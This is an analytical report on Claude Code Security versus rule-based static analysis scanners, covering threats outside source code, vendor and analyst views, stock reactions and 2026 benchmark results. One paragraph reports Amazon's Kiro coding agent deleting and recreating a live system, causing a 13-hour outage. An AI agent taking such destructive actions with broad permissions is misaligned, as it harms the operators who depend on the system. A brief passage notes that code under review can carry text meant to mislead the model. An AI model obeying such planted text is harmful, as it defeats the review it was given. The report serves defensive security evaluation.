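Claude Code Security and SAST tools both examine a program's source code before it runs. Vendors of code scanners argued about which approach works better, while analysts and security companies that sell other products focused more on the attacks that neither would reveal. CSIS points out that security failures often come from configuration, authentication, infrastructure and user behaviour, which tools that read source code cannot observe. For the same reason, these tools can't easily tell whether attackers could exploit a flaw in the live system.

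### Four ways into a firm with clean code

Suppose the invented billing firm has repaired both its customer search and its invoice page. Attackers can still get at the bills.

The application keeps its invoice PDFs in a cloud storage service. An employee who wants to share a few files with a supplier makes the whole folder public and forgets to change it back. Anyone who knows or guesses a file's address can now download it directly from storage, bypassing the function that checks ownership. Cloud security tools, such as those from Wiz and Orca Security, connect to a company's cloud accounts and look for settings like this. A code scanner might catch the mistake if the firm defines its cloud settings in repository files, but not if the employee changed the setting by hand on the cloud provider's website.

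Overly broad permissions can do as much damage as a public folder. *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, describes a case that the *Financial Times* reported on the day Claude Code Security launched. Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro had deleted and recreated a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error because somebody had given the tool excessive permissions. Forrester argued that the permissions mattered only because the agent made a decision that no reasonable developer would have made. Under either explanation, a scan of the application's source code would probably have found nothing wrong.

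A stolen login is even harder to find in code. An attacker sends one of the firm's accountants a link to a fake login page and collects the password. Accountants are allowed to see every customer's invoices, so the application shows them all to the attacker, as its programmers intended. Identity security tools deal with this problem. Okta's can require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and SailPoint's help a company control which employees have access to what. Good code can still limit the damage. If the attacker steals a customer's password instead, the repaired invoice page shows only that customer's invoices, whereas the original would have shown everyone's.

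The firm's application also depends on a free package that formats dates. An attacker takes over the maintainer's account and publishes a new version that sends the firm's database password to the attacker. The next time the firm builds its application, it automatically downloads the new version, even though the firm's own code hasn't changed. Software composition analysis (SCA) may miss the package until somebody discovers the attack and adds that version to a list. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, recommends monitoring dependencies, keeping an inventory of every component, checking that nobody has tampered with the finished program, and using controls that work while the program runs.

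SOCRadar writes that malicious dependencies and tampered build systems bypass source-level checks by design. This is true of a tampered build system, which can add harmful code that never appears in the source. A malicious package, however, often contains readable code, which a model might well recognise as suspicious if given it. But Anthropic's terms ban scanning third-party code, and the ban seems to cover a package that the build system only downloads. CSIS warns that code under review, particularly from an untrusted repository, can contain text meant to mislead the model.

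Finally, an attacker may not need to go through the application at all. For example, an employee opens an email attachment that gives the attacker control of a laptop. The attacker copies the passwords saved on it, then uses ordinary administration tools to log in to the billing server. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon, record what programs do on each device and look for behaviour like this. According to SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* (2026), CrowdStrike found that attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others. CrowdStrike sells EDR tools and so benefits from a low figure, but even a much longer average would leave little time to respond.

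Network tools can help by limiting what the laptop can reach. In *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, Otto (2026) explains that Zscaler's approach checks whether a user or program may use a particular resource, instead of trusting it because of where it connects from. If the employee wasn't allowed to use the billing server, this check could stop the attacker from reaching it.

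Claude Security can take some of this into account if customers describe it. They can tell Claude how they have deployed their code, who can reach it and which risks they have accepted, and Claude uses these notes to decide what to report and how severe it is. This should help with ranking, since a flaw in a page that only three accountants can open is less urgent than the same flaw on a public website. But the notes are no substitute for monitoring the live system. If they describe the storage folder as private, they become wrong as soon as the employee makes it public. Anthropic warns in its documentation for a related plugin that a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability from a scan.

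### Does better scanning prevent breaches?

Rapid7's *Claude Code Security and the AI Market Reaction* (2026) makes the strongest claim about these limits, arguing that AI code analysis is worth adopting but "does not, on its own, materially reduce enterprise breach risk", because breaches exploit misconfigurations, excessive permissions, identity gaps and exposed services. Rapid7 gives no figures on how breaches begin, and it benefits if customers believe this claim because it sells detection and response services.

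The claim is plausible for a company that writes little software. It is less convincing for the billing firm, whose original customer search would have given any logged-in user the whole customer table. Companies also run a lot of software they buy, and attackers exploit flaws in it. The customer usually can't scan this software, but the supplier can, so better scanning could protect many companies that never run a scanner.

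The post on ISACA's blog is more favourable to the tool but makes a similar distinction, calling Claude Code Security "a useful analysis capability, not an assurance system". In the post, assurance means being able to show that a company has found every instance of a weakness, can reproduce the result and has evidence that a regulator will accept. The training company QA sponsored the post, so it isn't ISACA's formal position.

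A company that wants assurance needs evidence beyond a scan, whichever scanner it uses. Claude Code Security doesn't provide that assurance, and SAST provides only part of it. SAST results are reproducible, but the standard rules miss too many access-control flaws to show that a scan found every instance.

The same post also says that the current version cannot easily understand how components interact or how an application enforces its trust boundaries, the points where it stops trusting data or users. This is surprising because Anthropic had advertised understanding how components interact as one of the tool's main strengths. The post describes no test, and the criticism is hard to reconcile with its praise for how the tool reads a whole codebase and follows data between functions. Its advice that companies also test running applications is still sensible, because many problems appear only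 when software runs under real conditions.

CSIS expects this kind of testing (DAST) to become more important and says three vendors, Invicti, StackHawk and Rapid7, will probably grow. For the repaired billing application, a DAST tool could confirm that the new ownership check works. It might also find the public folder if it followed the download links, but it would be unlikely to detect the accountant's stolen password.

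### Who stands to lose customers

CSIS and Forrester both think code-scanning companies have the most to lose, but they expect it to happen in different ways. In the CSIS explainer, research intern Peter Dohr writes that Claude Code Security could "severely impact" the core business of Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck because it does the same job as a SAST scanner and makes it available to more people. He also expects less demand for analysts who sort findings by hand. According to a post on ISACA's blog, the most disruption will instead be at consulting firms that sell long manual code reviews.

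Forrester writes that Claude Code Security isn't intended to replace SAST or fuzzing "for now", and puts more weight on price. It compares the launch with Microsoft's decision to include Defender for Endpoint in large customers' licences. A finance director who already pays for Claude may ask why the company also has a six-figure contract for rule-based scanning. If Anthropic's tool is good enough, a SAST vendor could lose customers to it even if the vendor's scanner finds more vulnerabilities. Semgrep made a similar point about customers who buy scanning only to meet a requirement.

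Anthropic's later pricing weakens this argument a little. Claude Security is billed by the token on top of an Enterprise plan, so a finance director would have to compare the cost of the scans with that of the existing contract.

Forrester also thinks that where AI agents write and maintain new code, they can find, fix and deploy changes almost in real time, so there is less need for people to rank flaws. Most organisations would not let an agent make large changes to older systems without supervision, so somebody still has to decide which repairs are safe and worth making. Forrester sees a continuing role for the established tools in that work.

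Both organisations also count SCA among the threatened products, which seems less justified. A new vulnerability can be published for a component that seemed safe the day before, even though nobody has changed the code. To catch it, a company needs an up-to-date list of known vulnerabilities, however well a model reads the code. ReversingLabs, which sells supply-chain security, lists newly disclosed vulnerabilities and indirect dependencies (the components that other components use) among the risks that go beyond insecure coding. Anthropic seems to agree, since it tells users of its plugin to keep running dependency scanners and static analysis alongside it.

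After the launch, share prices fell even at security companies that do not mainly sell code scanning. IT Channel Oxygen's *Did AI just kill cyber?* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike lost over 17% in two trading days, and Zscaler and Okta about 15% each. The four companies that CSIS considers most exposed are private, so investors could not sell public shares in them. Forrester's figures for 20 February suggest that investors did little to distinguish even listed companies by what they sell. GitLab, whose development platform includes a SAST scanner, fell 8.7% between the market's opening and close, while Okta, which manages logins, fell 8.3%. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software packages, fell almost 25%. Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026) reports that Barclays found the selloff "incongruent" and did not see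 the tool as competing with any company it covered. By 2 November, the 13 large security companies tracked in Privette's *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (2026) had gained 64.4% for the year. Many things could have caused that recovery, but the February prices are poor evidence that a code scanner can replace what these companies sell.

### What Claude told CrowdStrike's chief executive

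George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, responded to the selloff by asking Claude to build a tool to replace his company's products. Claude declined, and Kurtz posted the exchange on LinkedIn. Business Chief's *Anthropic’s Claude Code* also reports that Claude, when asked whether the new tool was a replacement for CrowdStrike, replied that the tool "competes more directly with static analysis tools (like Snyk, Checkmarx, or Veracode)" and that the two products "sit at completely different points in the security lifecycle".

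Claude's refusal to build the replacement proves very little, since it presumably couldn't have built a replacement for Veracode from a single request either. Its second answer is more useful because it describes the February product correctly, and CSIS and Forrester reached the same conclusion without asking Claude. But a chatbot's answer isn't a statement of Anthropic's plans, and Kurtz had an obvious reason to publish an answer that favoured his company.

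In *Claude Code Security and the Future of AI-Driven Cybersecurity*, Fattahi (2026) accepted Kurtz's distinction but thought it understated the risk. AI companies already reach millions of developers, and Fattahi thought their security products could realistically cover more of the lifecycle within 12 to 18 months. Forrester similarly expected AI companies to automate the detection and sorting of alerts in security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks. CSIS, by contrast, wrote that incident detection and log analysis would continue uninterrupted, though it allowed that more capable AI might later affect the companies that provide these services. SecureWorld reports that UBS analysts thought AI could put pressure on code scanning and some analysis of security logs, but that device protection and identity management depend on private data and real-time systems that a chatbot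 lacks.

Claude moved into this part of the market within a few months, partly through the established companies. When the product entered public beta in April, Anthropic named CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Microsoft Security among the partners building Claude into their own software. These companies now have AI agents to protect as well. In November, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion. One of its executives told Otto that CrowdStrike's software focuses on what an agent does on a device, while Zscaler's sets rules for what the agent can reach over the network.

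## Tests of language models against static analysers after the launch

In 2026 several companies and research groups ran language models and conventional scanners on the same code. Their results give some idea of the precision and recall that Anthropic left out of its launch announcement. However, no published test with scores seems to have used Claude Code Security during its preview, and only one used its successor, Claude Security. The rest tested Claude Code, its /security-review command, or a Claude model with the tester's own prompt.

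### Claude Security against a good prompt

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives*, published on 12 June 2026, reports a test of Claude Security, which then used Claude Opus 4.8. Semgrep ran it on open-source repositories whose vulnerabilities the company's researchers had already catalogued. Claude Security found 12.2% of the catalogued vulnerabilities, and 63.6% of the flaws it reported were real.

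Semgrep also wrote its own prompt for Opus 4.8, which described the target vulnerabilities, listed things to skip and recommended a way to investigate. With this prompt, the model reached 71.4% precision and 12.6% recall. Anthropic's product, using the same model, did slightly worse and cost far more, at $72.55 per real vulnerability against $0.77 with Semgrep's prompt.

Some of that difference may come from scope. The prompt directed the model to look for particular kinds of flaw, whereas Claude Security searches for many kinds and rechecks what it finds. If Semgrep scored only the target flaws, the $72.55 includes the cost of looking for other kinds. Semgrep had an interest in the outcome, since its own hybrid product was in the comparison and won.

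The test included no rules-only scanner, so it can't show whether Claude Security finds more than SAST does. It is also out of date, because Anthropic retired the earlier version of Claude Security on 23 November 2026.

Classmethod's hands-on article *I tried doing vulnerability scanning, detection, and remediation all in one go* also used the product, but only on a deliberately vulnerable single-file application. The scan required at least $600 of unspent credit to start and finished within five minutes. The article gives no score.

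### As many finds, far fewer false alarms

*Benchmarking Endor Labs AI SAST* (Johnson and Durieux, 2026) is probably the most useful source for comparing Claude with scanners on whole projects. Endor Labs, which sells an AI-based scanner, ran it alongside four rule-based tools, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on eight open-source projects. Its scanner found 192 real vulnerabilities, which the company advertises as 2.6 times Claude's total, 3.5 times Codex's and 2.4 times that of Semgrep's free edition.

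Dividing 192 by those numbers gives about 74 vulnerabilities for Claude, 55 for Codex and 80 for Semgrep. Semgrep, a free scanner, therefore found slightly more than Claude did, which is not obvious from the headline about beating frontier models.

Claude raised far fewer false alarms than Semgrep. Its precision was 71.8%, so it must have reported about 103 flaws to find 74 real ones, which means about 29 were false alarms. Semgrep raised more than 460 false alarms, and its precision was about 15%. At Tencent's figure of ten minutes per alarm, dismissing Claude's false alarms would take about 5 hours, and dismissing Semgrep's would take about 77 hours.

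Every other tool in the test missed 18 of the flaws that Claude reported, about a quarter of its total. But Claude also missed some logic flaws of the kind that Anthropic says its tool is good at finding. In the training application WebGoat, for example, a page verifies an account by asking security questions. The code counts the answers and checks any that belong to a question it recognises, but it doesn't require answers to the expected questions, so an attacker can get through by submitting two answers under invented question names. Only Endor Labs' tool reported this flaw.

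Johnson and Durieux attribute Claude's misses mainly to how little code it read. On a large Java codebase, Claude and Codex each examined less than 10% of the security-relevant code, and the part they examined changed from run to run. The rule-based scanners scanned every file they supported.

Endor Labs built its list of real vulnerabilities by pooling what all the tools had found and adding some from manual review. The list omits any flaw that everybody missed, which raises every tool's recall, and any flaw that only Endor Labs found lowers its rivals' recall. The company's own recall was 43.5%, which implies a list of about 440 vulnerabilities and a recall of roughly 17% for Claude. Endor Labs ran the AI tools several times and published an "aggregate" without saying whether it had averaged or combined the runs. If it combined them, a single run of Claude found fewer than 74 vulnerabilities.

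### When the tester chooses the file

Claude did better in a test where it did not have to find the relevant file itself. DeepSource's *Benchmarks*, an undated comparison from another vendor of AI code review, uses JavaScript and TypeScript vulnerabilities from a public collection. DeepSource describes the set as 165 real vulnerabilities, but it consists of 82 vulnerable pieces of code and 83 repaired ones. For each, a script deleted the relevant file, restored it as if a developer had just written it, and had Claude Code review the change through a /security-review command. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.5, an older model than the one used in Anthropic's February research.

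Claude Code found the vulnerability in 39 of the 82 vulnerable cases and wrongly reported it in 4 of the 83 repaired ones. Semgrep's free edition found the vulnerability in 20 cases and raised 7 false alarms.

DeepSource ranks the tools by F1, the combination of precision and recall that Gnieciak and Szandala also used. F1 is twice the number of correct reports, divided by that doubled number plus the false alarms and the misses. Claude Code's score is 78 / (78 + 4 + 43), or 62.4%, and Semgrep's is 40 / (40 + 7 + 62), or 36.7%. A tool needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. A tool that reported only one of the 82 flaws, with no false alarms, would have 100% precision but an F1 of about 2%.

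Claude Code's precision of 90.7% is less informative than precision figures usually are, because the scoring counted only whether a tool had reported the one known vulnerability in each case. False alarms about anything else did not lower a tool's score. Opus 4.5 also judged the reports, although it didn't see which tool had written each one.

Some of the vulnerabilities became public in 2017 or 2019, so Claude's training data may have included descriptions of them, which could have helped it find them. Claude was also prompted to ignore denial-of-service flaws, but any in the set would have counted as misses.

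Claude Code and Semgrep both missed a flaw in the text editor TinyMCE that resembles OpenAI's redirect example. TinyMCE filters out links that start with `javascript:`, because such links run code. If an attacker puts an encoded control character inside the word, the filter no longer recognises it, but the browser still does. Both tools evidently treated the faulty filter as effective.

### Small applications and the choice of score

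*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested three rule-based scanners, ten general-purpose models and two specialised AI tools. Pellew and Raza's company, Kolega.Dev, makes one of the specialised tools. The tests used 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications containing 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps. A trap is safe code that looks dangerous, such as a login function that passes a user's input to a database library that handles it safely.

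| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 39% | 81% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 50% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 46% | 57.8 | 47.7 |
| Semgrep | 21% | 18% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk Code | 28% | 17% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| SonarQube | 61% | 7% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

F3 works like F1 but gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Pellew and Raza prefer it because a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes an analyst a few minutes. Their own product ranks first by F3 but sixth by F1, behind five general-purpose models, so their claim that specialised tools lead under every metric is wrong.

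Which score is better depends on how much time a team has to review findings. Going by the published percentages, Kolega.Dev found about 210 more vulnerabilities than Sonnet and raised about 770 more false alarms. A bank might accept the extra false alarms, but a firm with one security engineer probably shouldn't.

The general-purpose models scored higher than all three scanners on every measure, including on flaws that data-flow rules should be well suited to finding. They found 95% of the SQL injections, compared with 32% for the rule-based tools. In Semgrep's 2025 experiment, by contrast, only 2 of the 38 SQL injections that Claude Code reported were real.

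Program size could explain much of this, as it seemed to in Gnieciak and Szandala's benchmark. The 26 applications average about 770 lines, with a vulnerability roughly every 30 lines. They are also public teaching projects, so the models may have seen them in training, as Pellew and Raza acknowledge. The scanners ran with default settings and might have found more with tuned rules.

The models didn't always finish, even on programs this small. Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of the 26 applications, and its recall of 46% counts every flaw in the other seven as missed. A later update, *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* (Hasan), reports a recall of 52% for Opus 4.8, 19% for Semgrep and 95% for a newer Kolega product.

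### The right kind of flaw in the wrong place

According to a summary by Clawdbytes, Trent Security, which sells an AI security agent, ran five tools three times each on 28 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. One score required only that a tool report the right category of flaw anywhere in the repository. The stricter score also required the tool to identify the file that the maintainers had repaired.

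| Tool | Right category | Right category and file |
|---|---|---|
| Trent's agent | 64.3% | 25% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 65% | 8.7% |
| Semgrep | about 43% | about 3.6% |
| CodeQL | not given | about 3.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | not given | 1.8% |

Claude Code's lead over the two scanners is small in absolute terms. A rate of 3.6% is one vulnerability in 28, and 8.7% is between two and three in 28. Trent's agent scored about 14 times as high as Codex on the stricter measure, although the summary gives a figure of 22 times.

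Clawdbytes treats the difference between Claude Code's two scores as a measure of noise, which is too harsh. A large web application may well contain several cross-site scripting flaws, and a tool that reports one other than the known flaw has still found a real one. Other reports elsewhere in the repository may be false. The two scores don't distinguish these additional flaws from false reports, so neither measures precision.

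The stricter score also penalises a wrong label. In the collaboration platform XWiki, Claude Code looked at the right file but classified a cross-site scripting flaw as an XML processing problem. A developer who opened that file might have found the real problem anyway.

Many academic benchmarks give the model the suspicious function or the change that introduced the flaw, so it does not have to search. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) compares a range of benchmarks and finds none that combines withholding the location, asking for the vulnerable file in a whole repository and testing the repaired version. *VulnGym* (2026) marks the entry point, the dangerous operation and the path between them in real repositories, so researchers can see which step an agent got wrong.

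### When the scanner is the answer key

*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative result for language models. It compares the Python scanner Bandit with three open models, gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5, on three open-source programs, and concludes that such agents are not currently suitable for SAST work. The paper's discussion gives the models' false-positive rates as 49% to 90%, but its results table shows a wider range, from 14% for qwen2.5 on one program to 89% for gemma3 on another.

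The models mistakenly flagged the constant `calendar.MONDAY` as a secret left in the code, and often reported problems at locations that didn't exist. Bandit scanned each program in under a minute, while each model took between one and four hours.

The recall figures are much less informative, because the study counted Bandit's findings as the correct answers. A model's recall was the share of Bandit's medium and high-severity warnings that the model also reported. No model could therefore beat Bandit, and finding a real flaw that Bandit had missed couldn't raise a model's score. Bandit gave only 41 such warnings. It gave none for the package manager Yum, yet the paper lists each model's recall there as zero.

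The study also provides very little evidence about frontier models such as those in Claude Security. The three models ran on a gaming laptop, and a script sent them one file at a time with a fixed prompt. They couldn't search for a function, test a suspected vulnerability or open a second file to look for a permission check. Yohn and colleagues write that closed models are likely to be significantly more powerful and that their agent may have been too naive to support strong conclusions.

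A better set-up can make a large difference, even on a laptop. The German security firm SRLabs ran a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a Mac with software to organise its work. The model produced about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6 on a financial application and a voting application, though this doesn't establish that as many of them were real.

### Why the figures disagree

Three of these tests give precision and recall for both Claude and Semgrep, or enough data to estimate them. Semgrep's June test adds figures for Claude only.

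| Test | What represented Claude | Code to search | Claude: precision / recall | Semgrep: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Durieux | Opus 4.7 with a prompt | Eight whole projects | 72% / about 17% | about 15% / about 18% |
| DeepSource | Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | The changed file | 91% / 48% | 74% / 24% |
| Pellew and Raza | Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | About 770 lines per application | 79% / 50% | 21% / 18% |
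| Semgrep | Claude Security with Opus 4.8 | Open-source repositories | 64% / 12% | not tested |

Semgrep's recall stays close to a fifth, while Claude's ranges from about an eighth to a half. Claude's recall was higher when it had less code to search, as one would expect of an agent that reads selectively. This suggests that its advantage in recall may disappear on the large codebases where companies most need help.

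Two vendors got poor results from Claude on short pieces of code, so having to search a lot of code can't be the only cause of such results. Moya describes a test on 100 real vulnerabilities and 100 harmless decoys in *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*. Claude Code and Codex raised almost no false alarms but missed more than nine in ten of the real flaws. ZeroPath gave Opus 4.6 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities. In the best of four set-ups, it found up to a quarter of them, with many false alarms and inconsistent results. Flaws planted for teaching are usually fairly obvious, but a function from a real project may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the rest of the program passes to it.

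Results also depend on the prompt. Claude Code's precision was 14% in Semgrep's 2025 test, which used a rather leading prompt. DeepSource instructed it to report only findings in which it had at least 70% confidence. Such a threshold probably causes some of the misses as well as removing false alarms. The models also improved between the two tests, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the higher precision in DeepSource's test is due to the prompt's wording.

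The choice of scanner often puts SAST at a disadvantage. The Semgrep figures in the table come from its more limited free edition. Paid tools do not necessarily do much better, though. Snyk Code's recall in Pellew and Raza's test was 17%. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested Semgrep's commercial edition, with about 2,815 rules, and CodeQL on 217 disclosed flaws in software that runs AI agents. Semgrep found 47 and CodeQL found 30. Together they found 68, with only 9 found by both, so each missed most of what the other found. The paper attributes the missed flaws to the scanners' rules, which look for operations that are typical of ordinary web applications but often absent from this newer kind of software.

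Finally, Endor Labs, DeepSource, Kolega.Dev, Trent, Fluid Attacks and Semgrep each published a test in which its own product came first on the score it emphasised. The companies chose the code, prompts and scoring, and could improve their own tools until they did well, so their winning margins deserve little trust. The ranking of the other tools is somewhat more reliable, because a company like DeepSource competes with both Claude Code and Semgrep and gains little by favouring one of them. In the three tests with figures for both, Claude's reports were more often correct than Semgrep's, and its recall ranged from about equal to Semgrep's to nearly three times as high.

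### The same code on another day

Tenable, a security company with early access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, spent a month and more than 500 hours testing it. According to Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, 11 specialists used over 40 billion tokens on source code, compiled programs and running applications. With the same prompt and target, the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by up to 30% between runs. The findings were also noisy and needed a lot of checking, but Tenable doesn't report precision or recall. Its table comparing the model with SAST describes general properties of the two methods and includes no results from a scanner run on the same code.

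Tenable estimates that continuous use could cost $500,000 a year per employee. It multiplied the $41,700 that one analyst spent in a month of intensive testing by twelve, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of occasionally scanning a company's code.

Two scans can differ by 30% in the number of findings and by more in which flaws they report. *Claude Security Stochastic Analysis*, an experiment on GitHub by eugeneorlov, reports eight valid runs on Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web shop. Each run produced between 18 and 38 findings. Of the 204 distinct findings, 185 appeared in only one run and none appeared in all eight. The same file sometimes appeared under two different paths, so the developer estimates the true number of distinct findings at 150 to 170.

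False alarms may account for most of this instability, since all eight runs together found only about 15 real flaws. False alarms that change with every run still waste work, because a team has to dismiss new ones each time.

Despite its title, the experiment seems to have used plain Claude Code. Its script requires the Claude Code command line and sends a prompt for a list of findings. Anthropic sells Claude Security as a managed service and also offers a plugin of that name, in which agents review each finding independently, so either might give more consistent results than plain Claude Code.

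Noise can fall considerably when the model must prove its findings. Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (3 August 2026) describes a month of running frontier models on the company's own code. The models backed their findings with exploits that Tenable could reproduce, and the company ended the month more enthusiastic than its first article suggests.

### Evidence from people who sell neither

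*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), by academic researchers who don't sell a scanner, compared the two methods on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. Semgrep's free edition found none of the four and reported 19 other issues. The language-model method found three, with a detection rate of up to 63%. Four vulnerabilities are too few to support firm conclusions, and the paper notes that Semgrep might have found more with better rules.

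Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. His project already used the static analysers CodeSonar, Coverity and CodeQL, along with continuous fuzzing, and fixed everything they reported. Stenberg writes in *A new breed of analyzers* that an AI-assisted search, mostly with ZeroPath's tool, then found more than 200 new potential problems.

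*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026, AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl within eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that AI-powered analysers are "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional ones. They can detect code that doesn't match its comment or breaks the rules of a network protocol, and they can use information about how third-party libraries behave. Stenberg has no product to promote, and his project had used both kinds of tool for long enough to judge them.

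However, the AI tools searched the code after the flaws that the scanners found had been removed. His experience is therefore strong evidence that models find flaws that SAST misses, but it can't show whether they would have found the flaws that SAST caught earlier.

Stenberg was much less impressed by Mythos Preview, which somebody else ran on curl for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged three to be false alarms and classed the other as an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg saw no sign that the model was much better than earlier AI tools and called the excitement about it mostly marketing. SecurityWeek reported the objection that the result may reflect curl's robustness more than the model's ability. This is reasonable, since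 many tools had already checked the code.

In November, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects and sends them the results. The first email reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that 3 were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

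Precision was thus 11% if only vulnerabilities count, or 91% if any real defect does. Anthropic's dashboard figure of 94.2% for its open-source findings comes from security firms it engaged, and curl's maintainers evidently apply a stricter standard. They had also recently tightened their criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, which lowered the count. All five vulnerabilities were low severity, and most of the other reports described problems that no user had ever encountered. Stenberg was glad to have the bugs fixed but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

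## Combining rules with models, and Claude Security's later features, March to December 2026

Most of the 2026 tests compared rules and models as alternatives, but a company can use both on the same code. The obvious way is to ask a language model which of a scanner's findings are real. OpenAI decided against this for Codex Security, the agent it had announced as Aardvark. Semgrep built a product that uses static analysis to direct the model to specific parts of the code.

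### OpenAI's reasons for starting without a SAST report

In its post of 16 March, OpenAI argued that the hardest vulnerabilities usually occur where a check doesn't guarantee what the rest of the program relies on, and aren't data-flow problems. Its example was a web application that checks an address before decoding it.

To see how such a check fails, suppose that an application may redirect visitors only to hosts whose names end in `.firm.example`. The check treats everything before the first slash as the host. An attacker submits an address with this host:

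`evil.test%2F.firm.example`

The characters `%2F` are an encoded slash. The check finds no ordinary slash, so it treats the whole text as one host name and accepts it because it ends in `.firm.example`. The application then decodes the address to `evil.test/.firm.example`. This makes `evil.test` the host and the rest the name of a page there, so the visitor lands on the attacker's site.

If a taint rule counts the check as a sanitiser, the scanner misses this flaw. If it doesn't, the scanner reports the flaw but also every redirect where the programmer decoded the address before checking it, which prevents this attack. Somebody could write a rule about the order of the two steps, but only after thinking of the mistake.

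OpenAI says Codex Security tries to prove such checks wrong. It can extract the few lines that transform the input and write a small fuzzer for them. For integer overflows and similar bugs, it can express the code's conditions as a logic problem and use the solver Z3 to search for values that satisfy them all.

OpenAI gave three reasons for not starting this work from a SAST report. The report shows which code another tool has already scanned, so the agent may focus too much on the same places. It also contains the scanner's assumptions about which checks work, and an agent that inherits them may only confirm or dismiss findings instead of investigating. Finally, OpenAI would find it harder to measure its agent's performance if some discoveries came from the scanner. This matters much more to OpenAI than to a customer, who just wants to know about the flaw.

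The post reports no experiment comparing results with and without a SAST report, so its argument is plausible but unproven. OpenAI also limited the argument's scope by still recommending SAST for enforcing coding standards and catching straightforward data-flow flaws, and by accepting that existing findings can help an agent with narrow, well-known kinds of bug.

### Letting static analysis choose where the model looks

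Semgrep's *Operationalizing AI-Powered Detection* (2026), published on 13 May, describes how its hybrid product, Semgrep Multimodal, works:

1. Static analysis selects candidates, the parts of the code most likely to matter for security.
2. For each candidate, Semgrep assembles a slice of the program, with the relevant functions, the calls between them, the path of the data and the surrounding conditions.
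3. A language model reads the slice and judges what the programmer intended, what ought to hold and whether an attacker could exploit the code.
4. Semgrep merges duplicate findings and filters out doubtful ones.

This suits the original invoice page of the invented billing application. No taint rule reports that page, but static analysis can easily list every function that answers a web request, because each one has a marker such as `@app.get`. The list includes the invoice page, so the model only has to decide whether an ownership check is missing. In its June article, Semgrep wrote that models are good at this kind of judgement but can overlook up to 90% of an application's endpoints, the places where it accepts requests.

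The selection step also makes results more repeatable. The same code always produces the same candidates, so only the model's judgement of each slice can vary.

Customers can add standing instructions about their own policies. In one beta test, the model kept reporting that a back-office user could open sensitive records. The customer added a note that this was intentional, and the reports stopped. The billing firm could do the same for its accountants.

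Semgrep tested the hybrid, its own product, on more than 90 vulnerabilities in four widely used open-source repositories. The hybrid found 8.2 times as many real vulnerabilities as Claude Opus 4.6 did alone, and its false-positive rate was 19%, compared with 41% for Claude. Semgrep published the detection results only as a ratio.

The hybrid can't have found more than all of the vulnerabilities, so, given the ratio, Claude alone found at most about 12% of them, or roughly a dozen. Because that number is so small, a few more finds by Claude would have reduced the ratio considerably.

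Semgrep doesn't define its false-positive rate, but it probably means the share of reports that were false. In that case, Claude raised about 7 false alarms for every 10 real vulnerabilities it found. Over the same code, the hybrid would have found 82 real vulnerabilities and raised about 19 false alarms. The hybrid would make much better use of a reviewer's time, although it would raise nearly three times as many false alarms.

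A new customer might also see a higher rate of false alarms than the reported 19%. Semgrep's first version of the hybrid found more flaws but raised additional false alarms. The company then cut those by 90% by re-examining only code that a change affects, which might not help on a first scan, when all the code is new. If the 19% includes this reduction, and the reduction removed no real findings, the rate without it would have been about 70%. Semgrep doesn't explain how it applied the step in the benchmark.

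By June, the hybrid's lead had fallen to 3.5 times against the newer Opus 4.8. Semgrep attributes the drop to a better prompt, which roughly doubled the model's recall.

| June test, both with Opus 4.8 | Precision | Recall | Cost per real vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Semgrep's prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| Semgrep Multimodal | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

The hybrid no longer had an advantage in precision, but it still found far more vulnerabilities. This fits Semgrep's explanation that static analysis mainly helps by showing the model code it would otherwise skip. The hybrid still missed more than half of the known vulnerabilities. Neither test shows how much the model adds to Semgrep's rules, because both compared the hybrid only with tools that rely on a model.

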